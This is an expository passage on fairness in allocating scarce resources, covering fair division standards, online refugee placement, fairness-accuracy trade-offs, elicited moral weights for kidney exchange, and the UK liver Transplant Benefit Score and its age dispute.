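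With $m$ groups, the best total without this rule is at most $m$ times the best total with it. The programme could always give each group an equal share of the places and fill them from the highest score down. Each group would then reach at least $1/m$ of its maximum, because its best candidates come first, and the best total without the rule cannot exceed the sum of the groups' maximums. This guarantee is useful for two groups, but for ten it allows the programme to lose up to 90% of its successes.

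The rule also weakens the incentive to collect better data, which Hardt and colleagues gave as a practical reason for equal error rates. If an institution's data on B get worse, B's maximum falls, and the institution can comply while doing less for B.

### Dividing things that are not alike

The places in the programme are all the same. An estate or a shipment of donated equipment is harder to divide, because the items differ and people value them differently. Fair division, the field that studies this problem, has two classic standards, envy-freeness and proportionality. A division is proportional if each of $n$ people gets at least $1/n$ of what they think the whole collection is worth. Neither standard can be met when two people want one valuable item that they cannot split.

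Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards. Envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1, permits envy if removing a single item from the other person's share would end it. The maximin share is a weaker version of the proportional share. Each person imagines dividing all the items into $n$ bundles and then receiving the worst one. The most she can be sure of getting this way is her maximin share,

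$$\mu_i = \max_{P_1,\dots,P_n}\ \min_j\ v_i(P_j),$$

where $v_i(P_j)$ is the value she puts on bundle $P_j$.

*Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) discusses Plaut and Roughgarden's three-item example. Suppose two clinics have to share a scanner, a freezer and a van, and value them as follows.

| | Scanner | Freezer | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
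| Clinic 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each clinic values the whole collection at 3, so its proportional share is 1.5. The clinic without the scanner gets at most 1 from the other items, so no division is proportional. It values the other clinic's scanner at 2, so no division is envy-free either. Each clinic's maximin share is 1, because the most even division it can make puts the scanner in one bundle and everything else in the other.

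An obvious solution is to give the freezer to Clinic 1 and the van to Clinic 2, then toss a coin for the scanner. Suppose Clinic 1 wins. It then has items it values at 3, and Clinic 2 has an item it values at 1. Clinic 2 has its maximin share and would no longer envy Clinic 1 if Clinic 1 lost the scanner, so the division is EF1. The division also has the highest possible Nash welfare, a measure based on the product of everyone's values (here 3 × 1). Maximising Nash welfare is proportional fairness applied to individuals.

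A stricter standard, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), requires that removing any single item from the other party's share would end the envy. The coin-toss division fails because Clinic 2 would still envy Clinic 1 for the scanner if the freezer were removed. Satisfying EFX requires giving one clinic the scanner and the other both remaining items, one of which it cannot use. The total value falls from 4 to 3, a price of fairness of 1.33. The coin-toss division does satisfy the original definition of EFX, which ignored items that the envious party does not value.

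This waste can occur even when everyone values every item above zero. Mahabadi and colleagues found such a case, with four people and eight items, in which every EFX division is wasteful, meaning that the four could rearrange the items so that someone gained and nobody lost. They say a computer can easily check this, since there are only 65,536 possible divisions.

Below, we consider which of these standards can be guaranteed when values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items.

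| Standard | Does a division that meets it always exist? |
|---|---|
| Envy-freeness or proportionality | No |
| EF1 | Yes |
| EF1 without waste | Yes, by maximising Nash welfare |
| EFX | Yes for two or three people; unknown for four or more |
| Full maximin share | Not for three or more people |
| 7/9 of the maximin share | Yes |

EF1 is easy to achieve if people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. Each person then prefers their own picks to anyone else's, disregarding the first item the other person took. EFX is much harder to achieve. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives an example with three people and eight items in which no allocation satisfies EFX. The values in this example are not additive, because having one item can make another less useful. A computer search found the first version of the example, which then guided a conventional proof.

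*Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) shows that no method can always guarantee everyone more than 20/21 of their maximin share, with a counterexample involving only four people. *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fraction below 100%, such as 99%, can be guaranteed to everyone once the group is large enough. But the proven guarantee improves very slowly as groups grow, so it is little help in a dispute among ten people or even a thousand.

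These guarantees don't fully apply to the 600-place programme if each group is treated as a single claimant that values places by the successes it would have with them. Allocating places in score order maximises the product of the groups' successes, but it gives A 500 places and B 100. B has 50 successes with its own places and would have 90 with A's, so it envies A, and removing one place from A would hardly reduce that envy. The guarantee fails because the groups' values are not additive. B's first 100 places are worth half a success each, and the rest are worth a tenth. Since the places are identical, the only way to fill them all without envy is to give each group 300, which is demographic parity.

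### People who arrive over time

So far, the person dividing the goods could see everyone's claims before deciding, but a refugee agency has to place this week's families without knowing who will arrive next week. *Online Fair Division under Eligibility Constraints* (Biburger, Megow and Shahkarami, 2026) summarises how this limits fairness guarantees. If items arrive one at a time and must be allocated immediately, no method can guarantee three or more people any fixed fraction of their maximin share, and EF1 cannot be guaranteed either. In general, no method can guarantee even proportionality up to one item, which is weaker than both, but this is possible when everyone agrees on each item's value.

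For this reason, many online methods promise fairness only on average. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two groups that each ask for one unit when only one exists. One group must get nothing, so no policy can guarantee both groups even a small fraction of their demand. A food bank that opens every day can still give each group its fair share over many days.

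Suppose the allocator knows how likely each kind of request is, and all groups have equal priority. Let $R$ be expected demand divided by the stock. A policy can then give each group, on average, at least $1/(1+R)$ of its expected demand, and no policy can guarantee more in every case. If the stock equals expected demand, this share is only half, because demand exceeds the stock on some days and leaves units unused on others. If the pattern of requests does not change over time, the share rises to at least 63%. A policy that must meet each request in full or refuse it cannot match these guarantees.

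En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, apply individual fairness to the same kind of problem. People arrive in batches, and the system assigns each of them to one of several locations by lottery. For any two people $i$ and $j$ in the same batch, the rule is

$$\gamma\,(u_i - u_j) \le d(i,j),$$

where $u$ is a person's expected outcome, $d$ is the distance between the two people, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the rule stricter.

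In their example, 5,000 refugees arrive in 50 batches, and two cities have 2,500 homes each. Half of the refugees have a 70% chance of finding work in the first city and a 30% chance in the second. Suppose the others have chances of 69% and 31%. To maximise employment, a planner sends everyone of the first type to the first city and everyone of the second type to the second. About 2,525 people find work, but the first type now has a 70% chance of finding work and the second type a 31% chance, a gap of 39 percentage points between people whose chances in either city differ by only one point. With $\gamma=1$, the two types have a 51% and a 49% chance of going to the first city, and about 2,501 people find work. The price of fairness, which is the ratio of the first employment total to the second, is therefore about 1.01.

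En and colleagues prove that the price of fairness grows at most in proportion to $\gamma$, provided that people who use up different resources do not count as identical. This result assumes a planner who knows in advance who will arrive. Their online method works without that knowledge. It estimates the value of each location's remaining capacity, finds the best fair lottery for the current batch after subtracting the estimated value of the capacity it would use, and then updates the estimates. Its expected shortfall relative to the fully informed planner grows with the square root of the number of batches, so the average shortfall per batch shrinks.

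A test of the method used survey data from 3,674 refugee families in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, with a model's estimates of each family's chance of finding work at six sites. With full foresight, the price was 1.01 at $\gamma=1$, 1.09 at $\gamma=2$ and 1.36 at $\gamma=4$. Without the rule, about a quarter of the pairs compared would have violated it at $\gamma=1$.

The fairness rule reduced employment more when the agency lacked foresight. At $\gamma=1$, an expected 2,376 families found work under the fair online method, compared with 2,584 under an online method with no fairness rule, a ratio that is also 1.09. The rule prevents unequal treatment only within a batch, so two identical families who arrive a month apart can still have very different prospects. Because it equalises chances rather than results, one of two identical families in the same batch may go to the capital and the other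 to a remote camp.

### Do constraints always make decisions less accurate?

A constraint can never raise the best possible total, so the price of fairness is never below 1. But it can be so close to 1 that nobody would notice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found this in four settings with fixed capacity:

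- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, could not inspect all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- The crowdfunding site DonorsChoose supplied public data for a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 classroom projects at risk of going unfunded.

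In each case, the original models had much higher true positive rates for some groups than for others. In the Kansas data, the rate for white people was 50% higher than for everyone else, and the largest disparity, in El Salvador, reached 250%. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalise the rates while keeping the total number selected the same. They set the cut-offs using earlier records and tested them on later ones. The disparities shrank substantially, and the share of selected cases that had the outcome changed by no more than 1 percentage point. In Kansas, where that share was at least 48%, losing a full point would mean a price of fairness of about 1.02.

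Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. With few places, everyone near the cut-off has a fairly high chance of having the outcome, so exchanging one person for another makes little difference to how many of those selected have it. The models may also have predicted about equally well for each group. The 600-place example illustrates the first reason if we vary the number of places and require the programme to satisfy equal opportunity.

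| Places | Best total | Total under equal opportunity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 400 | 200 | 160 | 1.25 |
| 600 | 300 | 200 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 340 | 280 | 1.21 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 1 |

With 200 places, the programme can equalise true positive rates by choosing 125 high scorers from A and 75 from B, and it loses nothing. With 1,600, it also loses nothing, because it can take every high scorer and give the remaining 1,000 places to B's low scorers, who are as likely to benefit as A's. The loss is greatest at 600 places, where the last person selected has a 50% chance of benefiting and the next person has 10%. Goethals and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. The loss was usually low when capacity was very small or very large, and it peaked in between, near the number of people a model would select without a capacity limit. They conclude that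 studies with no capacity limit overestimate the loss for programmes whose capacity is far above or below that number.

However, tight capacity alone does not keep a constraint's price low. Goethals and colleagues prove that when a programme selects a much smaller share of people than would benefit, a constraint can have only a small effect on the overall true positive rate, partly because that rate is low to begin with. This limit does not apply to the success rate per place, which sometimes changed a lot in their experiments when capacity was low. The programme with 600 places for 120,000 people had very tight capacity and a price of about 50, because its scores did not help predict who in B would benefit. So the second reason that Rodolfa and colleagues give probably matters at least as much as the first. Their Kansas results are consistent with this, since the success rate was essentially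 unchanged at every list size they tried.

These four cases all concern a single criterion, equal true positive rates, and are too few to show that fairness constraints usually cause little loss of accuracy. They do show that a manager should measure that loss before rejecting a constraint because of it. This is not difficult with past records. The manager can count how many places would go to different people, and compare the outcomes of those who would lose a place with the outcomes of those who would gain one.

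If the loss is large, an institution can sometimes achieve equality by adding capacity instead. Goethals and colleagues note that this is often politically easier than taking places from a group that already has them, but it is not always realistic. The 600-place programme would need 500 more places to satisfy equal opportunity and still have 300 successes. It would need 1,000 more to raise B's true positive rate to A's original 62.5% without taking any places from A.

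All these figures also depend on the records being right about who benefits. If the programme has under-recorded successes in B, and B's low scorers really have a 30% chance of benefiting rather than 10%, demographic parity leads to 40 fewer successes instead of 80.

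## Can the trade-off be learned from people's moral judgments?

Under demographic parity, the 600-place programme would have 80 fewer successes. Past records can show how large that loss is, but not whether equality is worth it. In one proposed method, called preference elicitation, researchers ask people to judge many cases in which two people need the same scarce good. They then fit a model to the answers and let the model set the priorities. American policymakers have already used one such method to turn values into weights for allocating organs, according to *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026).

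### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients have willing donors whose kidneys are incompatible with them, so the donor in each pair gives a kidney to the patient in another. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that provides the most transplants, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the moral judgments of ordinary people to break these ties. Exchanges already use weights to favour some patients, but committees often set them in an ad hoc way that outsiders cannot follow.

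The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four attributes that should affect a patient's priority and four that should not. Workers named age 80 times as an attribute that should count and 10 times as one that should not, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) came next. The researchers kept these three attributes and gave each two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

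That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 online workers saw every pair and chose which of the two patients should get a single kidney.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
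| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches. If patient $i$ has score $p_i$, the model's estimate of the chance that a random respondent prefers $i$ to $j$ is

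$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

For the top two patients this gives 1/1.236, or 81%.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of trades that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never gives up a transplant to save a preferred patient, because the researchers had not asked anyone to weigh one life against two. Without that restriction, an algorithm that maximised the total score would save one patient of the first kind rather than four of the second, whose scores add up to 0.94. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, regard this as the main weakness of the scores. Even if 90% of people would save a young patient before an old one, the young patient's life is not necessarily worth nine times as much.

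Freedman and colleagues then ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The exchange matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly that chance of a match without the scores, but using them made the exchange match the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

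The size of the scores mattered very little. When the researchers replaced them with numbers between 0.993 and 1 in the same order, the results were nearly the same. This makes the objection from Noothigattu and colleagues less worrying, but it also means that a modest majority can prevail every time. The fitted scores imply that about 60% of respondents would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old who rarely drinks, if both are otherwise healthy, but the younger patient gets the kidney whenever a tie comes down to those two.

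### Letting models vote

Noothigattu and colleagues had a more ambitious plan, for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which people such a car should spare. About 1.3 million visitors had made 18 million choices, or 14 each. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights $\beta_i$ for each visitor, covering 23 features such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. They then averaged the weights:

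$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i.$$

If the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not dictate an answer, it would choose the option $x$ with the highest score $\bar\beta \cdot x$. The researchers prove that, in this kind of model, every common voting rule would accept that option. The choice among these rules therefore doesn't matter, but only because the averaging has already combined the voters' preferences into a single set.

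In a test on 3,000 dilemmas, the averaged weights agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how much is lost by averaging, but they cannot show that the individual models were right about the visitors, and 14 answers per visitor is a small sample. In a simulation with 20 voters and 30 answers from each, the learned models picked the correct winner 84% of the time.

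In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a much smaller group of people who knew the decision far better. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue has to choose which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, will receive each donation. The participants were a few dozen of the charity's employees, volunteer drivers, and representatives of the organisations that give and receive the food. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, say that many participants compared as many as 100 pairs and that the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. Each participant has a separate model, which ranks the possible recipients of each donation and gives them points by rank. The total points decide the order of the recipients.

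Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues found that both the procedure and the distribution of food became fairer. *WeBuildAI* also reports that the work exposed inconsistencies in the charity's past decisions. The participants' confidence is fairly weak evidence, because people who helped build a system may be inclined to think well of it. The inconsistencies are more persuasive, because they suggest that the models did not have to be very good to improve on the decisions they replaced.

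This design gives participants real power, whereas Amsterdam only consulted welfare recipients about its system for choosing which applications to investigate. But the voters that Noothigattu and colleagues list represent the organisations that receive food, and asking them is not quite the same as asking the people who eat it.

### People who hesitate or change their minds

A model of someone's choices is useful only if those choices reflect a view the person holds. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, put 15 kidney cases to two groups. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin" and did so in 275 of 930 answers.

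When people had to choose, 83% of their answers went to the more popular patient in each pair. If everyone who wanted a coin toss had picked at random, the figure would have been about 77%. If they had split the same way as the people who did choose, it would have been 89%. So a researcher can neither discard the coin tosses nor count each as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only in how much they drink, one having three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most would flip a coin if they could. A model trained on the forced answers would therefore learn to penalise the fourth drink, even though most people would rather ignore it.

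In a larger survey, the researchers fitted several models of indecision to the responses of each person who had chosen the coin at least once. Some people seemed to choose it when the patients were nearly equal, and others when both had a strong claim. An allocation system might reasonably hold a lottery for either reason, but the two reasons would call for lotteries among different patients.

People also change their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 52 people who judged kidney allocation cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases came up twice in every session. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy cases, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on the controversial cases. People took longer over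 answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness was probably not the cause. Changes were also more common when the two options scored nearly equally under a person's own weights.

The researchers then fitted models to different sessions and compared their predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of possible cases, on average. Models of two different people agreed on 73%. Models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to few answers.

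Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger sample in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They followed 404 people through at least three sessions, and participants changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated cases. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. People also change their answers to other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8–20% of people reversed their view on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models with human respondents, describes hesitation and disagreement over kidney cases as pervasive.

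How much this matters depends on what causes the changes. Noothigattu and colleagues expect most noise to cancel out across many voters, and they are largely right when the noise is random. If people divide 60 to 40 on a case and everyone gives the opposite answer 13% of the time, a large survey will still find a majority of about 57 to 43. In a panel of a few dozen people, noise can easily reverse a close result.

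Changes in one direction do not cancel out. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. If these participants had worked out what they cared about, a model should use their later answers, but if they were tired, it should use the earlier ones. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons too.

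### When the majority sets the weights

If 60% of respondents hold one set of weights and 40% hold exactly the opposite, the average points in the majority's direction, so the minority disagrees with every decision based on it. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raised this problem, and *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy.

They treat each set of weights as an arrow. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, two people whose arrows are $\theta$ degrees apart agree on a share $1-\theta/180$ of all pairs. Instead of averaging the weights, Baharav and colleagues choose the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. In the example, that means minimising

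$$0.6\,\theta^2 + 0.4\,(180-\theta)^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the majority. The answer is 72 degrees, so the majority agrees with 60% of the rankings and the minority with 40%. The researchers prove that, for cases spread in this way, every group gets at least its proportional share of agreement.

However, if both groups care only about age and want opposite things, the new arrow has to put most of its weight on some feature that neither group mentioned, so for them it works rather like a lottery.

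Baharav and colleagues also tested the rules on real judgments from Moral Machine, from the 404 kidney participants and from 19 of the food charity's voters. Views within each set were similar enough that averaging did about as well as the new method. But the paper's standard is lenient when each person counts as a separate group. It requires only that each of the 404 kidney participants agree with a quarter of 1% of the rankings. Under all five rules tested, the worst-served kidney participant agreed with about a third of the rankings, fewer than the half expected from a coin toss.

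Averaging respondents' weights remains a natural choice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses it for heart transplants and notes that it amounts to maximising the respondents' average welfare, measured by their own weights. The respondents need not be the patients, and they may gain from misreporting their views. For example, a hospital with many older patients could understate how much age matters to it. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* therefore recommends designing the surveys so that respondents gain nothing by answering strategically.

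Prejudice is harder to deal with, because averaging people's judgments does not remove a bias that most of them share. Freedman and colleagues left out race, which most of their respondents thought should not count, but they accept that subtler bias could remain. Keswani and colleagues used kidney cases that included how many hours a week a patient would be able to work after the transplant. Giving weight to that feature would count against many disabled patients, even if no respondent was thinking about disability. Moral Machine went further and described potential victims by sex, fitness and profession.

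Even an unprejudiced majority can be wrong about what is fair. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Moral Machine's original purpose was to describe people's preferences, and asks how anyone would know that a decision based on them was moral. In the kidney study, for example, every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match before the researchers added the scores. The scores introduced a ranking, although nobody had asked the respondents whether patients should be ranked at all. The coin tosses that McElfresh and colleagues recorded suggest that many might have said no.

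Defenders reply that somebody's judgment has to set the weights. A committee that chooses them in private has prejudices too, and philosophers have not agreed on a theory that could replace that judgment. With elicited weights, anyone can at least read the table of eight scores, object that it treats heavy drinking as worse than a history of cancer, and use the simulation to see who would lose. Freedman and colleagues wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the real weights, with expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission. They did not recommend using their own numbers.

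This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid moral judgment altogether. It is less convincing as a defence of letting the survey decide, because a hospital that inspects the weights and rejects one is relying on a standard that did not come from the survey. The models also become less transparent as they grow. Eight scores fit on a page, but few people could predict the result of averaging over 23 features in a new case.

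A fairness constraint can limit the harm. Freedman and colleagues already required the maximum number of transplants, regardless of the public's preferences. A kidney exchange could also guarantee a minimum chance of a match for every kind of patient, including 70-year-old heavy drinkers with blood type O, and use the elicited scores only to break the remaining ties.

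## What happened when Britain allocated livers by predicted benefit?

The kidney scores came from an experiment and only broke ties. Britain gives predictions a much larger role in allocating livers. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has used statistical predictions to decide who gets the first offer of many donated livers. There are far fewer livers than people who need one. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026).

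Before 2018, the local transplant centre usually had the first offer of a liver, and its doctors gave it to the sickest suitable patient. In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant asked a working group to find the rule that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three candidate rules in an explainer for patients. Livers could go to the people most likely to die without one (need), to those who would live longest with one (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra life (benefit). The charity says these goals "would each pick a different person". The working group recommended benefit, which became the basis of the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS).

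### How the score works

When a liver becomes available, a program predicts how long each eligible patient would survive with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The program counts survival only over the next five years. If $S_1(t)$ is the chance that the patient is alive after $t$ years with the liver, and $S_0(t)$ is the same chance without a transplant, the score is

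$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_1(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_0(t)\,dt,$$

usually expressed in days.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 inputs about the patient and six about the donor. The patient inputs include age, type of liver disease, kidney support and blood measurements such as bilirubin and sodium, plus the size and number of tumours for patients with liver cancer. The donor inputs include age, cause of death and diabetes. The original version of the scheme had 21 patient inputs and seven donor inputs, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's introductory slides.

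Some patients bypass the score. People whose livers have suddenly failed come first, as do some children and people who need several organs. A random draw reserves about a tenth of the remaining livers for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that a survival score would tend to overlook. The program ranks these patients by waiting time. The draw is a fairness constraint because it reserves livers for a group regardless of how its members would have scored.

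The score also covers only donors who were declared brain-dead. If a donor died because their heart stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, reports 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. In that time, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers that they had accepted for patients named by the score.

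### What a five-year limit does

Suppose two women match the same liver. Ruth is 60 and would live one more year without a transplant or 15 with one. Amy is 30 and would live three more years without a transplant or 40 with one. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat these predictions as certain.

| Years counted | Ruth's gain | Amy's gain | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Ruth |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | Ruth |
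| 20 | 14 | 17 | Amy |
| Whole life | 14 | 37 | Amy |

With a five-year limit, each woman's survival with a transplant counts as five years, so they differ only in how soon they would die without one. Doubling the limit doesn't help Amy, who overtakes Ruth only if the limit exceeds 17 years.

The real predictions follow much the same pattern. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant. Predicted survival with a new liver over those five years is therefore about 4.5 years for most groups. As a result, the score mostly measures need, although it was justified over the old system on the grounds that it also counted survival after transplant. The developers chose five years because they had good data for that period but not for longer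 ones. In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group warned them that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

There is still a good argument for offering the liver to Ruth. Amy can wait up to three years, and if another suitable liver arrives in that time, both women live. If Amy gets this liver, Ruth will probably die. But this assumes Amy's turn will come, and new patients like Ruth keep joining the list.

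### Fewer deaths, at least at first

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scheme's designers tested it. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated allocation for patients whose records they had not used to build the models, ranking the patients by need, by utility and by the difference between the two. They chose the difference after comparing deaths on the list and years of life under each ranking.

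In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), and patients survived longer from the day they were listed (p = 0.005). Survival after a transplant did not get worse, which had been a risk if livers went to sicker people.

The results over a longer period are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, that figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. NHS Blood and Transplant found no significant change in survival at 90 days or one year after a transplant.

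These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the score. Britain began offering livers nationally instead of regionally at the same time, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change accounts for some of the early improvement, because livers could now reach very sick patients in regions that had been short of them. Transplants from deceased donors also fell from 1,017 in the year before the scheme to an average of about 883 a year afterwards, a period that includes the pandemic, while new registrations stayed at roughly 1,170 a year. With fewer livers for the same number of patients, some rise in deaths would be likely under any rule.

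### Patients who seemed healthier with cancer

A scheme can reduce total deaths while making serious mistakes about one group. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then gave the same patients liver cancer and recalculated their scores. Adding a small tumour roughly doubled their predicted survival without a transplant, and a large tumour raised it by about half, so the cancer made them less likely to get a liver.

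In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

The program used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or otherwise healthier. If so, each model could have predicted well for patients like those it was fitted to, but comparing a cancer patient's score with a non-cancer patient's could still have given absurd results. Checking calibration within each group might not have revealed this problem. Attia and colleagues found it by changing one fact about a simulated patient and observing the effect.

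NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022 to correct the problem. In May 2023, it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

### The dispute over age

In 2024, the same researchers and several colleagues examined the role of age. They took records of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit, added representative synthetic data for the remaining inputs, and calculated what the program would predict. The older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease on three standard measures. One was the British UKELD score, which is based on blood tests and normally has to reach 49 before a patient can join the list. Both groups had a median UKELD of 56.

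| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Three quarters of the older patients scored at least 1,116, while three quarters of the younger ones scored no more than 1,095. Some older patients could expect an offer even with a UKELD score below 49, but many younger patients needed one above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease. American and continental European allocation scores did not favour either age group.

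Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest that he exaggerated, though not hugely. agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

It is less clear how wrong the predictions are. Older people may really die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, but the waiting-list data could exaggerate the difference. This is partly because the sickest patients often left the list when they got a transplant, so nobody knows how long they would have lived without one. The five-year limit is a separate problem that would remain even if every prediction were accurate.

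Counting more years would probably reduce the older patients' advantage, but it might not put the youngest adults first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had transplants with those who did not, over a longer period. The estimated gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. These estimates also have a time limit, so they may leave out much of what the youngest patients gain.

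### Which aims did the scheme serve?

The dispute about age is partly a dispute about which of several aims should come first. Ruth and Amy show how they conflict.

| Aim | Who goes first | What happened after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Most life within five years | Ruth | Improved in the first two years |
| Most life overall | Amy | Unknown, because the evaluations did not count whole lifetimes |
| Most urgent first | Ruth, if urgency means risk of death; neither, if it means severity and their blood results match | Fewer early deaths on the list, but younger patients had to be sicker to get an offer |
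| Equal mortality across ages | Whoever belongs to the age group with more deaths | Improved |
| A fair span of life for the young | Amy | Worsened |

The fourth row is the best defence of how the scheme treats age. The researchers who criticised the scheme in 2024 acknowledge that mortality evened out across the age range after it began. Older patients had been dying at a higher rate, and moving livers from younger to older patients helped correct this. Someone who thinks a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old have equal claims to survive the wait could reasonably call the result fairer.

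Someone who thinks a 30-year-old has a stronger claim because she has had less life would call the same result unfair, even with equal death rates. Death rates also don't measure what happens to people who survive the wait. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, described being too ill to work by the second year and having to restart a career from nothing.

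Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to help younger patients: collecting better data, constraining the ages of recipients, or removing age from the score. They dislike removing age because the remaining data can often act as a proxy for a removed input. That may be less of a problem here, since the standard severity scores hardly differed by age. The bigger problem is that if older patients do die sooner at the same severity, ignoring age would let their death rate rise again. A constraint on recipients' ages would also shift livers toward younger patients, but whoever set it would have to state how many.

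### Opening the score to patients

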